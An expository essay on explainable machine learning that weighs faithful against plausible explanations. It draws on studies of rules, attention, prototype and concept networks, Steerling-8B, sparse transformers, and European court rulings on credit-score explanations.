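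In earlier work by Paulheim, people trusted rules more when the conditions were related. They would accept that a city has a high quality of living because it is a European capital of culture and home to many book publishers. The rule seemed less plausible if the second condition was about airlines founded in the city instead. Related conditions don't necessarily make a rule more accurate. In data on French unemployment, rules that combined latitude with longitude divided the country in much the same way as rules that combined geography with population.

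### Doctors who found the tree too short

Crowdworkers have little at stake in whether a mushroom rule is right, and Fürnkranz and colleagues list the absence of experts among their study's limitations. Doctors have complained about short explanations for a different reason. In *Machine Learning for Medical Diagnosis*, Kononenko explains that pruning decision trees to make them more general leaves paths with only a few features, and that physicians often felt such trees described the diagnosis very poorly. Kononenko credits this finding to a 1989 study by Pirnat and colleagues.

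The physicians preferred explanations from a naive Bayesian classifier, a model that combines the evidence from every feature as if the features were independent once the diagnosis is known. Its calculation is a sum:

log₂ P(diagnosis | all features) = log₂ P(diagnosis) + the sum over features of log₂ [P(diagnosis | feature) / P(diagnosis)]

Each term is an amount of evidence in bits. One bit doubles the probability of the diagnosis, and minus one bit halves it. Kononenko prints a 15-line explanation for a patient with a broken hip, for whom a variant of the model correctly predicted recovery without complications. The patient's general health before the injury counts 0.52 bits in favour, and one classification of the fracture counts 0.30 against. The totals are 2.01 bits in favour and 1.03 against, and the difference of 0.98 bits nearly doubles the probability of an uncomplicated recovery.

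Kononenko (1993) called it surprising that physicians rated these explanations above those from decision trees. The doctors said they reach a diagnosis in a similar way, by adding up the evidence for and against it. So they may have liked the table because it resembled their own reasoning rather than because it was long. It also showed the evidence against the prediction, which a tree path doesn't. Kononenko's support for the finding includes long discussions with physicians, which are informative but don't distinguish between these possible reasons.

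Whether people welcome extra detail may depend on how well they know the subject. In a 2011 study described by Fürnkranz and colleagues, Allahyari and Lavesson asked 100 students to compare models for two datasets. The students found larger models easier to understand for a dataset about labour, which they probably knew something about, but smaller models easier to understand for one about contact lenses, which they probably knew little about. The researchers suggest that the extra steps helped when people could make sense of them. But the study used only two datasets, so another difference between the topics could also explain the result.

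Experts also care whether each condition in a rule counts in the direction they expect. Pazzani and colleagues (2001), in *Acceptance of Rules Generated by Machine Learning among Medical Experts*, trained a rule-learning program on two medical screening problems, one of them dementia. They ran it with and without monotonicity constraints, which enforce the expected directions. Under these constraints, for example, a worse score on a memory test could never be a reason to rule dementia out. Experts were on average more willing to use the constrained rules, which were at least as accurate as the others.

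This may reconcile the doctors' preference for detail with the earlier objection to redundant conditions. When the lender's path listed no bankruptcy, no court judgment and few missed payments among the reasons for a refusal, the extra conditions all favoured approval. A letter that added a second late payment to the reasons would probably seem more convincing, even if that condition was equally redundant. None of these studies tested this directly.

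### One disease or two

Some laboratory results suggest that people prefer short explanations. Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, asked students to explain an alien's two symptoms. One disease could cause both symptoms, or two other diseases could each cause one. When students were not told how common the diseases were, 96% found the single disease the most satisfying explanation.

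That is a sensible answer if all the diseases are about equally rare, since having two of them is then less likely than having one. Lombrozo therefore gave another 144 students the number of cases in a population of 750 aliens. In the most extreme version, 50 had the single disease, while 610 and 620 had the other two. If the diseases are independent, the share of aliens with both of the others is

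610/750 × 620/750 ≈ 0.67

compared with 50/750, or about 0.07, for the single disease. Over a third of the students still chose the single disease, although it was ten times less likely.

Across all versions, the students took account of the numbers but behaved as if the simpler explanation had started with a fourfold advantage. For example, when two diseases were twice as likely as one, this advantage would make the single disease seem twice as likely as the two. Information that clearly supported the complex explanation could overcome this preference.

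Johnson, Valenti and Keil (2019), in *Simplicity and Complexity Preferences in Causal Explanation*, found that people preferred simpler explanations for some questions and more complex ones for others. Participants compared creatures with one disease and creatures with two, on a scale from −5 (one disease) to +5 (two). Their answers averaged −2.19 when they were asked which kind they would be more likely to meet, and +1.41 when they were asked which was more likely to develop both symptoms. People seem to treat simplicity as a sign that an explanation is probable in advance, and complexity as a sign that it fits the facts. In another experiment, their preference for one disease was weaker when diseases caused their symptoms only some of the time, which made the fit uncertain.

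Other studies find that people prefer more causes. The Psychonomic Society's *Towards Understanding Real World Explanation* describes an experiment by Zemla and colleagues based on explanations from Reddit. People preferred two causal mechanisms together to either one alone. In five later experiments, Zemla and colleagues (2023) found that people care less about simplicity when explanations describe how a cause produces its effect, because more causes then give a fuller account. *Plural Causes*, however, reports that people sometimes judged an explanation with two events better than one that added a third, perhaps because the longer list misled them about what the outcome depended on.

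Statistics can also change people's preference for simple explanations. *Why We're Wired to Love Simple Solutions*, from Neuroscience News, reports experiments with 2,820 people who preferred simple causes when they had no figures on how reliable or common the causes were. When they had figures, the preference often shrank or reversed. Liquin and Lombrozo's *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations* also found, among 544 adults, that the preference depended on how the causes were connected.

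These results apply to rules only with some care, because a condition differs from a cause. A second disease is an extra event that must have happened, so adding it makes an explanation less probable. The ring on a mushroom's stalk is a fact the reader can already see, so adding it doesn't lower the explanation's probability, but it may still make the explanation seem to fit better. If Johnson and colleagues are right about how people use complexity, this could be why nobody in the rule experiments showed the strong preference for simplicity that Lombrozo found.

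### Liking an explanation and doing well with it

Recent studies of automated explanations give equally mixed results on length. In the meeting-schedule study from *Explainable Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems*, people preferred a two-step explanation more strongly over a four-step one than over a three-step one. When participants in *Empirically Testing Explanation Preferences in Computational Argumentation* built their own explanations from a set of arguments, they chose sufficient and minimal ones more often than the baselines predicted. But in *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026), the difference in length between two explanations did not predict which product people chose. The framing of the benefits and mentions of what other people do had larger effects.

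Layout can matter too. *Less or More* (2025) tested explanations of a language model's recommendations on very small screens. People accepted recommendations about seven percentage points more often when the explanation was always visible and clearly structured than when it was unstructured text. But they tended to rate the structured version as less satisfying, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

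People don't necessarily do best with the explanations they prefer. The 30 participants in *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025) ranked explanations in ordinary language far above decision trees, but made fewer consecutive mistakes with the trees. The ordinary-language explanations did better on most other measures. *Less is more* found that simplified causal models led to the best decisions, whichever models people had asked for.

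Some of the things that sway people are relevant to whether a rule is true. A doctor uses medical knowledge when rejecting a rule that counts memory loss as evidence against dementia, or when looking for a relevant condition in a rule. Layout and the fame of a Wikipedia article are not evidence that a rule is true. People tend to ignore the number of cases behind a rule, though it is good evidence. Acceptance can reflect any mix of these factors, so a lender can't tell from an applicant's reaction which of them produced it.

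None of them bears on faithfulness. The short and long mushroom rules could each be copied exactly from a different model, and preferring the long one would not tell people which model had made the prediction. The rule format may also make people more likely to accept a prediction they should question. A 2025 survey, *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, reports that explanations in the form of rules or examples often made people rely more on a model's predictions, including the wrong ones. This risk applies to faithful rules too, because a model can follow its own rule exactly and still be wrong about the mushroom.

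## Neural networks designed to explain themselves

Nearly every model described so far uses features that people had already chosen and named, such as missed payments or the smell of a mushroom. Photographs don't come with named features, so engineers have tried to build neural networks that work out their own features but keep part of the calculation readable. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reviews dozens of these designs. In many of them, an opaque network turns the raw input into intermediate quantities, and the explanation comes from a simple step, often a weighted sum, that turns those quantities into the answer.

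### Attention weights

Attention was the first such design to cause a serious dispute. In the classic version, a recurrent network reads a text one word at a time and produces a vector, or list of numbers, for each word. The attention step gives the vectors weights between 0 and 1 that add up to 1, then passes the weighted sum of the vectors to the final step. Researchers drew the weights as a heat map over the words. If "dull" had a weight of 0.8 in a film review, they took that word to be the main reason for a negative prediction.

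In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace tested whether attention weights show how important each word is to a model's prediction. They compared the weights with two other measures of importance, based on how the output responds to small changes in the word and to its deletion. They also shuffled the weights, and searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that left the prediction almost unchanged. According to the summary in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), the weights didn't consistently correlate with the other measures, and many alternative sets of weights gave similar outputs.

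A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose the network reads "dull film", and its final step would score the vector at "dull" as −2. If the recurrent network has carried the bad news forward, the vector at "film" may also score −2. Weights of 0.8 and 0.2 then give

0.8 × (−2) + 0.2 × (−2) = −2

and so do weights of 0.2 and 0.8. The heat map changes completely and the prediction doesn't change at all.

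Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that Jain and Wallace's argument assumes a prediction has only one valid explanation. They also pointed out that Jain and Wallace had searched for alternative weights separately for each text. A real network computes its weights for every text by the same procedure, so finding alternatives one text at a time doesn't show that any network would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained whole networks to match the original predictions with different attention weights. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) used the same method and obtained different weights on classification tasks, but not on question answering or on judging whether one sentence follows from another. In those last two tasks, the weights may be more closely tied to the answer, or the training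 method may have failed.

The objection about exclusivity seems right, since the loan applicant with two disqualifying problems also had two correct explanations. But the example above has a different problem, which Madsen and colleagues described in 2024. Attention weights accurately measure how much of each vector went into the sum, but not how much each word mattered, because an opaque network has already mixed the words together. The heat map correctly shows the last step but may mislead readers about the input, and few would suspect this because it is so easy to follow.

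### "This looks like that"

A prototype network predicts by comparing the input with representative cases it learned in training. The design's slogan, "this looks like that", comes from ProtoPNet, an image classifier from 2019. In ProtoPNet, an ordinary image network first converts each region of a photograph into a vector. The classifier then measures how close these vectors are to its prototypes, which are vectors taken from regions of training photographs. It keeps the closest match for each prototype, converts the distance into a similarity score, and computes a weighted sum of the scores for each class.

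Suppose a bird photograph scores 4.0 for similarity to a woodpecker's red crown and 2.5 for similarity to its striped wing, with weights of 1.0 and 1.2. The total for "woodpecker" is 4.0 + 3.0 = 7.0. The explanation shows two pairs of image regions and the exact contribution of each pair to the total. Pairs of pictures are very easy to follow as explanations.

But "looks like" is an interpretation of a short distance between two vectors. In *This Looks Like That... Does It?* (2021), Hoffmann and colleagues showed that deliberately altered images, and even ordinary JPEG compression, could lead ProtoPNet to incomprehensible decisions. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2022) tested several kinds of visual explanation with nearly 1,000 people and found that their judgments of similarity differed from the similarity computed by prototype networks. The explanations also led people to trust wrong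 predictions. Attentive readers may therefore be put off by a match that looks odd, but people who should be more careful can also be persuaded by one that looks natural.

A vector can also contain information from outside its region, for the same reason that attention vectors mix words, so the picture of a red crown may show only part of what the network matched.

### Scores with names

Concept bottleneck networks explain their answers in words rather than the pictures that prototype networks use. One part of the network scores a list of concepts that people have named, and a simple formula turns the scores into the answer. Training examples need labels for the concepts as well as the outcome, and training penalises errors in predicting either.

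A lender might use such a network on applicants' written statements. Suppose it scores "stable employment" and "clear plan for the money" from 0 to 1, and then computes

log-odds of repayment = −1 + 3 × stable employment + 1 × clear plan

An applicant with scores of 0.95 and 0.5 gets −1 + 2.85 + 0.5 = 2.35. She can check this arithmetic as easily as she could check the lender's earlier formula.

Now suppose another applicant has an equally steady job but mentions a gambling debt. No concept on the list covers gambling. Training rewards good predictions of repayment, so the network may learn to give her 0.60 for stable employment. That score matches the concept labels slightly less well, but the improvement in predicting repayment is larger. Her log-odds fall by 3 × 0.35 = 1.05. A letter saying that her employment score lowered the result would describe the formula correctly and sound reasonable,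 but she would conclude that the lender had doubts about her job.

Concept scores can encode information beyond the concepts they are named for, a problem researchers call concept leakage. One remedy is to train the scores separately, so that errors in the final answer can't change them. In 2021, Mahinpei and colleagues found that leakage does occur and that natural remedies don't fully prevent it.

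### A language model with 33,732 named concepts

The company Guide Labs has applied the concept design to Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) begins with a definition of faithfulness that replaces the elusive "reasoning process" with two conditions. Madsen also led the 2024 critique of attention.

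One condition is agreement. If an explanation attributes 1.4 of the model's score for the word "goal" to the concept "sports", then removing the concept should lower that score by 1.4, within a stated tolerance. The other condition is validity, which requires that the model's training included this kind of change. Otherwise, its response might only reflect unfamiliar input. The earlier hidden baseline, a penguin with a bill and flippers of zero length, would fail this second condition.

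Steerling's design follows from the definition. It learns to write by restoring words that the training program has hidden behind a mask, so "no word here" is a familiar input. Just before the output, the model splits its internal vector into a weighted sum of 33,732 named concepts, a weighted sum of about 101,000 unnamed ones that it found for itself, and a residual. The final step is linear, so the score for each possible next word splits the same way:

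score = named concepts + unnamed concepts + residual

For "goal", the named part might consist of 1.4 from "sports" and −0.2 from "formal tone". Adding 0.9 from unnamed concepts and a residual of 0.5 gives a total of 2.6.

This sum is always exact because the residual is defined as whatever the concepts leave over. It would be exact even if the concepts were meaningless. Madsen and colleagues therefore measure the share of each score that comes from concepts, using the absolute sizes of the parts. In the example, the share is (1.2 + 0.9) / 2.6, or 81%. Steerling's was 88% before instruction training and 89% after. But this share includes unnamed concepts, and a reader can't learn much from being told that concept 70,412 contributed 0.3. In the example, named concepts account for only 46%.

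The explanation can also be long. Late in training, the researchers limited the model to 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts at a time, but the explanation for each word can still have up to 160 terms. They shorten it by adding up contributions over a passage and showing the largest. They don't claim the whole model is understandable. The concept module makes up about 4% of the parameters, and the rest of the network, which decides how active each concept is, remains opaque.

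Steerling uses Integrated Gradients, a method that people also apply to ordinary networks, to show which input words mattered. The method gradually moves each word's vector from the mask to the real word and adds up the changes in the output along the way. Guide Labs considers this valid because the model was trained with masks. The training included masks and real words, the two ends of the path, but not the blends between them.

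### Do the names fit?

A trillion words are too many to label by hand, so a language model wrote tags for 44 million passages, software grouped the tags by meaning, and the language model named the groups. A smaller model then labelled the training text. A language model rated the relevance of these labels on new passages at an average of 2.94 out of 5, where 3 means the concept is moderately present. People rating smaller samples at various stages gave scores about 0.4 higher.

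In the human study of the concept names, nine annotators saw lists of words typical of 100 concepts, without the names, and found a recognisable idea in 55% of cases and noise in 17%. Eight annotators then rated possible names for 34 of the lists. The machine's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, names written by other annotators averaged 3.50, and names borrowed from similar concepts scored 2.72 or less. People evidently find the machine's names sensible. But the word lists came from labelled text, not from Steerling's computation, and the study didn't test whether annotators could follow or believe an explanation of anything Steerling wrote.

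A more direct test of the model used a language model to rate how well the words that each concept most strongly promotes fit the concept's name. The average rating after instruction training was 3.81, where 4 means a good fit with some noise. The words that a concept makes less likely can be stranger. Subtracting the concept "academic and commercial publishing" made "problem" and "breakpoints" more likely, so a faithful explanation could list publishing as a reason against writing "breakpoints", which few readers would find believable.

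Leakage is possible here too. In the researchers' example, a "sports" concept might also carry information about gender. Its contribution would still be numerically correct, but its name would be misleading, which they class as a failure of "semantic" faithfulness. To discourage leakage, they often replaced the model's concept scores with the training labels, but they phased this out in the later stages because no labels exist when people use the model. They also measured how much the named and unnamed parts overlap, but that can't show whether "sports" carries information about gender.

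Adjusting the model's concepts shows why validity matters. After the main training run, the researchers added concepts' vectors inside the network to push its writing towards those topics. About a third of the concepts never became active at any strength, and the writing got worse. The researchers attributed both problems to the lack of such changes in training. After they included some in a later training stage, the score for expressing the concept rose from 1.07 to 1.25 out of 2, and the quality score rose from 0.97 to 1.06. On the earlier version, asking for the topic in the prompt had scored 0.91 for expressing the concept and 1.59 for quality.

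### What the concepts cost

Steerling averaged 51.6% on seven standard tests before instruction training, compared with 57.8% for six open models of similar size from 2023 to 2025. After instruction training, it averaged 33.6% on six tests, while five comparison models averaged 45.4%. The other models used 2 to 16 times as much computation, so these gaps don't measure how much interpretability lowers a model's scores.

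The researchers made a better comparison by training smaller models with and without the concept module. They conclude that the module has a small, fixed effect on how performance improves with computation, and that the concept measures improve as models grow. The largest of these models used about 3 × 10^20 operations, roughly 1/250 of Steerling's total. Their curve predicted an error of 2.61 for Steerling, fairly close to the actual 2.72, but this checks only the curve for models with the module. The claim that the loss in performance stays small at Steerling's size is still an extrapolation.

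### Networks with most of their connections removed

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to make the inside of the network readable as well. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small language models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. This leaves each neuron with few connections, which a person may be able to trace.

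The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to close quoted text. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the network, called a circuit, that could still do the task. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar overall performance.

The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention step uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark. Like a path through a decision tree, this explanation describes the model's own steps.

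To check the circuits, the researchers froze everything else in the models at its average value, and the models could still do the tasks. When they removed only the circuits, performance collapsed. They acknowledge that freezing is an imperfect test of faithfulness, and it wouldn't meet Guide Labs' validity condition because the models were never trained in that state. A prediction about new cases is more convincing evidence. Another circuit estimates how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. A long list should dilute this average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The complete model made this mistake, as did ordinary models of similar ability.

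There is little evidence that people can follow such circuits. The researchers themselves interpreted three, chosen because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. They thought two of the three would be difficult to trace without knowing the task in advance. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and the researchers doubt that sparse models will ever match the best models. They have started training sparse models alongside ordinary ones to help interpret the ordinary ones, but this again uses a second model to explain the first, which reading explanations directly from a model was supposed to avoid.

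A circuit explains how a model does one task, but a weight in it may do something else on other text. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) looked for descriptions of individual weights that hold across different text. They removed one weight at a time, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places, such as "the word is *import* or *from*".

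Suppose removing a weight raises the model's error by 0.10. If restoring the weight only where the rule applies reduces that increase to 0.02, the rule recovers 80% of the effect. If restoring it only where the rule doesn't apply leaves an increase of 0.09, those places account for 10% of the effect. The score is the smaller of 80% and 100% − 10%, which is 80%. A rule needs at least 75% to pass.

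In OpenAI's model, 15% of the sampled non-zero weights had a rule that reliably passed tests on new text. In two models trained on simple stories, the share was 9.6% for the sparse one and 1.5% for the ordinary one. The true shares may be higher, because the rules could refer only to nearby words, not to meanings. Even a successful rule describes only when a weight matters, not what it computes.

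### What does a learned concept mean?

The features in the lender's original formula had meanings before training began. A missed payment, for example, is an entry in a record, whatever weight the model gives it. A learned concept, prototype or neuron means whatever the network responds to, and its name is a hypothesis about what that is. Choosing the names in advance, as Guide Labs did, gives training a target but doesn't guarantee that the network learns the concepts they describe.

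Researchers test a hypothesis about what a concept represents by removing the concept and observing how the output changes, collecting examples that activate it, or asking a person or another model what those examples share. They use the same methods on opaque networks. A network designed to explain itself therefore still needs post-hoc explanation, but for the parts of its explanation instead of its prediction.

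This affects what a refused applicant can contest. If the lender's formula counts a payment as missed when she made it, she can send a bank statement. If the letter gives her 0.60 for stable employment, she can confirm that 3 × 0.60 is 1.8 and prove that she has had the same job for ten years. But if the 0.60 is low because of a gambling debt, that proof doesn't address the reason for the low score, and she couldn't learn that from the formula.

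## Making a faithful explanation plausible, and whether to

A lender can describe its model exactly in its refusal letters and still find that applicants can't follow the letters or don't believe them. The argument for making such letters more plausible has three steps:

1. The purpose of an explanation is to help its recipient understand a decision.
2. An explanation that she can't follow or doesn't accept gives her no understanding.
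3. An explanation therefore has to be plausible as well as faithful.

*Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions* adds the practical reason that experts such as doctors may be unwilling to trust a model's predictions without an explanation. Even an accurate model doesn't help patients if doctors ignore it.

Jacovi and Goldberg strongly disagree that a good explanation has to be plausible. People explain things for purposes such as teaching, checking someone's understanding, assigning blame, and persuading. Persuasion is a goal of the person giving the explanation. A refused loan applicant wants to know how the lender reached its decision, not to be persuaded that the decision was right, even if it was. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that pursuing plausibility is an ethical issue, especially when the model is wrong, because a persuasive explanation can make an innocent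 mistake more like a lie.

In their film-review example, a system bases its decision on the word "Iran" but shows the reader only "disappointed". This could happen without anyone intending it. If engineers train the system to select the words that people would give as reasons, training rewards it for leaving out "Iran", because people avoid giving a country's name as a reason for disliking a film.

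### Understanding without agreeing

The second step of the argument is right that an applicant learns nothing from an explanation she can't follow, but wrong to treat an implausible explanation the same way. If she learns that a bug favoured applications from odd-numbered days, she understands why she was refused, even though she thinks the reason is absurd.

She has to accept that the letter describes the model, because she won't learn anything from an explanation she thinks the lender invented. To show her that it does, the lender can let her or an auditor check the letter against the model, which doesn't require the reason to sound sensible.

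This suggests a middle position, in which explanations must be comprehensible but nobody adjusts them to be more convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg's own view is close to this. They argue that a user who can follow the steps a model took can decide for herself whether those steps are plausible.

The two aims can be hard to separate. Changing "revolving utilisation" to "credit use" makes a letter easier to follow. "Irresponsible borrowing" may do so too, but it adds a judgement that isn't in the model. Clarity can also be persuasive. In some of the apartment-pricing experiments described earlier, people who could see a simple formula's weights corrected an absurd price less than people who couldn't.

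A lender can check which effect it is having by looking at who appeals. Suppose 100 refused applicants get the old version of a letter and another 100 get the new one, and 20 refusals in each group result from a mistake in the data. With the old letter, 12 of those 20 people appeal, as do 8 of the other 80. With the new letter, only 4 of the 20 and 2 of the 80 appeal. Appeals have fallen from 20 to 6, but 8 of the 14 missing appeals would have been justified, so the drop alone doesn't show that the new letter is better.

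Persuasion is easier to defend when a model is much better than the people who use it. If a model diagnoses 90 of 100 patients correctly and doctors alone diagnose 80, an explanation that persuades the doctors to follow the model every time helps ten more patients. But suppose the doctors would have been right about six of the model's ten mistakes. If they could tell when to overrule it, they could get 96 right. The model's record on past patients is a better reason to trust it than a well-written explanation, because the record is evidence that its predictions are right.

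### A phone contract for ten euros a month

European law requires something close to the middle position. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, known in court as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The agency gave CK a score and told her it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. But this information suggested that her credit standing was very good, so the Vienna court hearing her case saw clear signs that the information didn't match the real assessment.

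An expert appointed by that court thought the agency should disclose the formula, CK's value for each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. The expert thought it should also list scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check this information.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) took a different approach in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. It held that CK was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. A complex mathematical formula alone, or a description of every step in detail, would not meet that standard. The agency also couldn't use the complexity of the calculation as a reason to refuse an explanation.

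The court required the explanation to be faithful ("actually applied") and comprehensible ("intelligible"), but not to convince anyone that the decision was right. Its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), states that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. A letter that persuaded CK not to challenge it would defeat that purpose.

The court also suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. The original applicant has log-odds of 1.4 under the lender's logistic formula, and she needs zero or less. The lender could tell her that she would have got the loan with credit use of 13% or less, or with no missed payments and credit use of 40% or less. Clearing the missed payment alone would leave her at 0.6, so she would still be refused. Staying in her job for 35 more years would also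 get her approved, but the lender could reasonably omit that option.

The ruling doesn't forbid lenders from sending a formula, and a short one with a clear explanation might well be acceptable. According to *Explaining Credit Scores*, an NYU commentary on the case, the information arguably has to cover how raw data become feature values and how those values become a score. LG Bayreuth, a German regional court, took a similar view in its *Endurteil v. 29.04.2025* (2025), which requires an explanation of which inputs affect a score, how, and with what weight.

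A company that argues the information is a trade secret must show it to a regulator or court, which decides how much the applicant may see. This could help keep explanations faithful, because a court can compare the explanation with the real calculation even when the applicant can't.

Later rulings have mostly concerned who is entitled to an explanation. Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), held in June that the right applies only if a specific automated decision significantly affected the person. The possibility that a company relied on a score isn't enough.

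In October 2026, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on claims by four people against SCHUFA, the country's largest credit agency. Reuters' *Schufa erzielt am BGH Teilerfolg über Auskunftspflicht* (2026) reports that the four must show that their scores put them at a disadvantage, but that it is enough to show a contract fell through around the time SCHUFA sent out the score. A lower court will now examine whether that happened. The article *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* objects that people get the right to an explanation only after they have been harmed.

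The court also found SCHUFA's explanations from 2023 inadequate. They listed scores, rating levels and probabilities in tables and referred people to a website for more information, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Schufa-Urteil*. Even if every number in such a table is correct, a reader may not learn from it why she got those numbers.

The ruling applied the old law. A new section of the data protection act is due to take effect in November 2026, and *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by Germany's federation of consumer organisations (vzbv), describes it as the first comprehensive statutory basis for scoring. Reuters reports that the new section requires SCHUFA to explain its calculations even to people who have suffered no disadvantage.

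### Changing the model

A company can make its explanations easier to follow or believe by changing the model itself. The explanations remain faithful if they come directly from the model that makes the decision, but the new model may predict less well.

SCHUFA did this in March 2026, when it reduced about 250 data attributes to 12 criteria that people can use to recalculate their own scores, according to Mondaq's *The 2026 SCHUFA Score Reforms And Implications For Financial Services Firms*. Each criterion earns a whole number of points. mobiFlip's *Neuer SCHUFA-Score* lists up to 264 points for a record with no payment problems, 94 for 20 years at the same address, and 55 for having a mortgage. The highest values for the 12 criteria add up to 999, the maximum score.

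Someone with a mortgage and 750 points is in the "good" band, which runs from 709 to 775. She can work out that without the mortgage she would have 695 points, which is only "acceptable". This is the kind of information the CJEU suggested. The points let her understand her score but don't justify it, and she may still think it odd that borrowing a large sum raises her score or that moving house can lower it.

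Whole-number points can also change decisions. The lender could replace its formula with a card that gives 8 points for each missed payment and 3 for each full 10% of credit use, subtracts 2 for each full five years in the job, and refuse anyone with more than 10 points. The original applicant gets 8 + 18 − 2 = 24 points and is still refused. But an applicant with no missed payments, 39% credit use and two years in the job would be refused under the formula, which gives her log-odds of −1.0 + 1.17 − 0.08 = 0.09, and approved under the card, which gives her 9 points. Ignoring the difference between 30% and 39% makes the card easier to use but less precise.

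Limits on size can raise error much more. Jacovi and Goldberg compared networks that must decide from a few selected words with similar networks that read the whole text. For one design, FRESH, the error was between 0% and 90% higher across eight datasets. An increase of 90% would take an error rate from 10% to 19%. The increase therefore depends heavily on the task, and a company can measure it only by training both models.

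### Forcing weights in the expected direction

Engineers can also constrain training so that no feature gets a weight with an unexpected sign. As described earlier, medical experts tended to prefer rules learned under such constraints, and those rules were at least as accurate. The drawbacks of a constraint depend on why the unexpected sign would have appeared.

With two nearly identical credit-use figures, forbidding negative weights rules out the formula with weights of 3 and −2 but allows one with 0.5 and 0.5, which makes almost the same predictions. With the two scalp sensors, the same constraint makes the predictions much worse, because the best formula subtracts the second sensor's noise from the first sensor's reading. If the second weight can't be negative, the best choice is zero, so the formula uses only the first reading. If signal and noise vary equally and independently, that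 reading accounts for just half of the variation in the signal.

Experts can also edit a model after training. Suppose an expert sees that a past bankruptcy looks safe in a lender's records only because of how loan officers chose whom to approve, and changes the weight on bankruptcy from −0.8 to 0.5. This adds 1.3 to a bankrupt applicant's log-odds, which raises a predicted risk of 5% to about 16%. The model's explanations remain faithful, but this weight now reflects the expert's judgement, not a pattern in the data. The edited model will also do worse on the old records, where bankrupt borrowers really were safe, even if it predicts better for new applicants, so the lender can't use its usual accuracy test to tell a good edit from a bad one.

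### Choosing among equally accurate models

Sometimes an explanation can be made more believable without losing accuracy. The study of rearrest records described earlier found thousands of small trees with nearly the best score, and many of them made identical predictions. Of these, a court could choose the tree whose tests came in the most natural order without changing any decision.

Models with the same accuracy can also make different predictions. Suppose two models are each right about 850 of 1,000 applicants. If each model's 150 mistakes are about different people, the models disagree about 300 applicants. A lender that chooses the model with the more sensible weights is also choosing who gets a loan, so it should check who would be affected before treating the choice as a matter of presentation.

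The choice can also mislead people about the data. If 40 models are about equally accurate and 38 of them associate a past bankruptcy with lower risk, a lender might pick one of the other two because it looks right. Someone who reads that model's explanations will see nothing unusual and may take its sensible weights as evidence that the data fit common sense, when the weights mainly reflect the lender's preference.

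A hidden surprise may be worth knowing about. Suppose a lender has these records:

| Group | People | Defaults | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No missed payments, never borrowed before | 600 | 90 | 15% |
| No missed payments, has borrowed before | 400 | 16 | 4% |
| One missed payment | 500 | 40 | 8% |

If the lender's features include missed payments but not whether someone has borrowed before, the model treats the first two groups as one. Together they have 106 defaults among 1,000 people, or 10.6%, so people with no missed payments appear riskier than people with one. A loan officer would find this absurd. If the lender requires that predicted risk never fall as missed payments rise, the most accurate model gives all 1,500 people the same risk, about 9.7%.

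The constrained model looks more reasonable, but it greatly overestimates the risk of people who have borrowed before and always paid on time. The unconstrained model makes the same mistake, but its strange result gives someone a reason to investigate, as the asthma rule did in the pneumonia project. If the lender then adds a feature for previous borrowing, the model can predict 4% for borrowers with a clean record and 8% for those with one missed payment. This makes the explanation more plausible and the predictions more accurate.

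A lender that wants to constrain its model can keep this warning by first training an unconstrained version and looking at where the two differ. Similarly, when choosing among equally accurate models, it can record how many share a pattern before picking one that doesn't.

### Changing the presentation

A lender can instead keep its model and change how it describes the result. The predictions stay the same, but the description may become less faithful.

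One option is to explain the decision by contrasting it with an alternative. Jacovi and Goldberg draw on social science research, according to which people who ask "why?" usually mean "why this rather than that?" Thirst explains why someone drank water rather than nothing, but not why he drank water rather than tea. A full answer would have to cover every alternative, which is usually too much to take in.

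Suppose a lender offers a small loan to anyone with credit use of 50% or less, and a full loan only if they also have no missed payments. An applicant with a missed payment and 60% credit use gets neither. Her credit use fully explains why she didn't get the small loan, but only partly explains why she didn't get the full one. If the lender mentions only her credit use, she might lower it, apply for the full loan again, and be refused because of the missed payment. The lender therefore needs to find out which loan she is asking about, or state which refusal it has explained.

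Another option is to group related features and add up their contributions. This works well for the two credit-use figures, whose separate contributions had confusingly opposite signs but whose total made sense. But a total can hide something the reader should know. If sex contributes 0.6 to a woman's risk and age contributes −0.5, a lender could report that "personal circumstances" contributed only 0.1. The total would be correct, but she wouldn't learn that being a woman had counted heavily against her.

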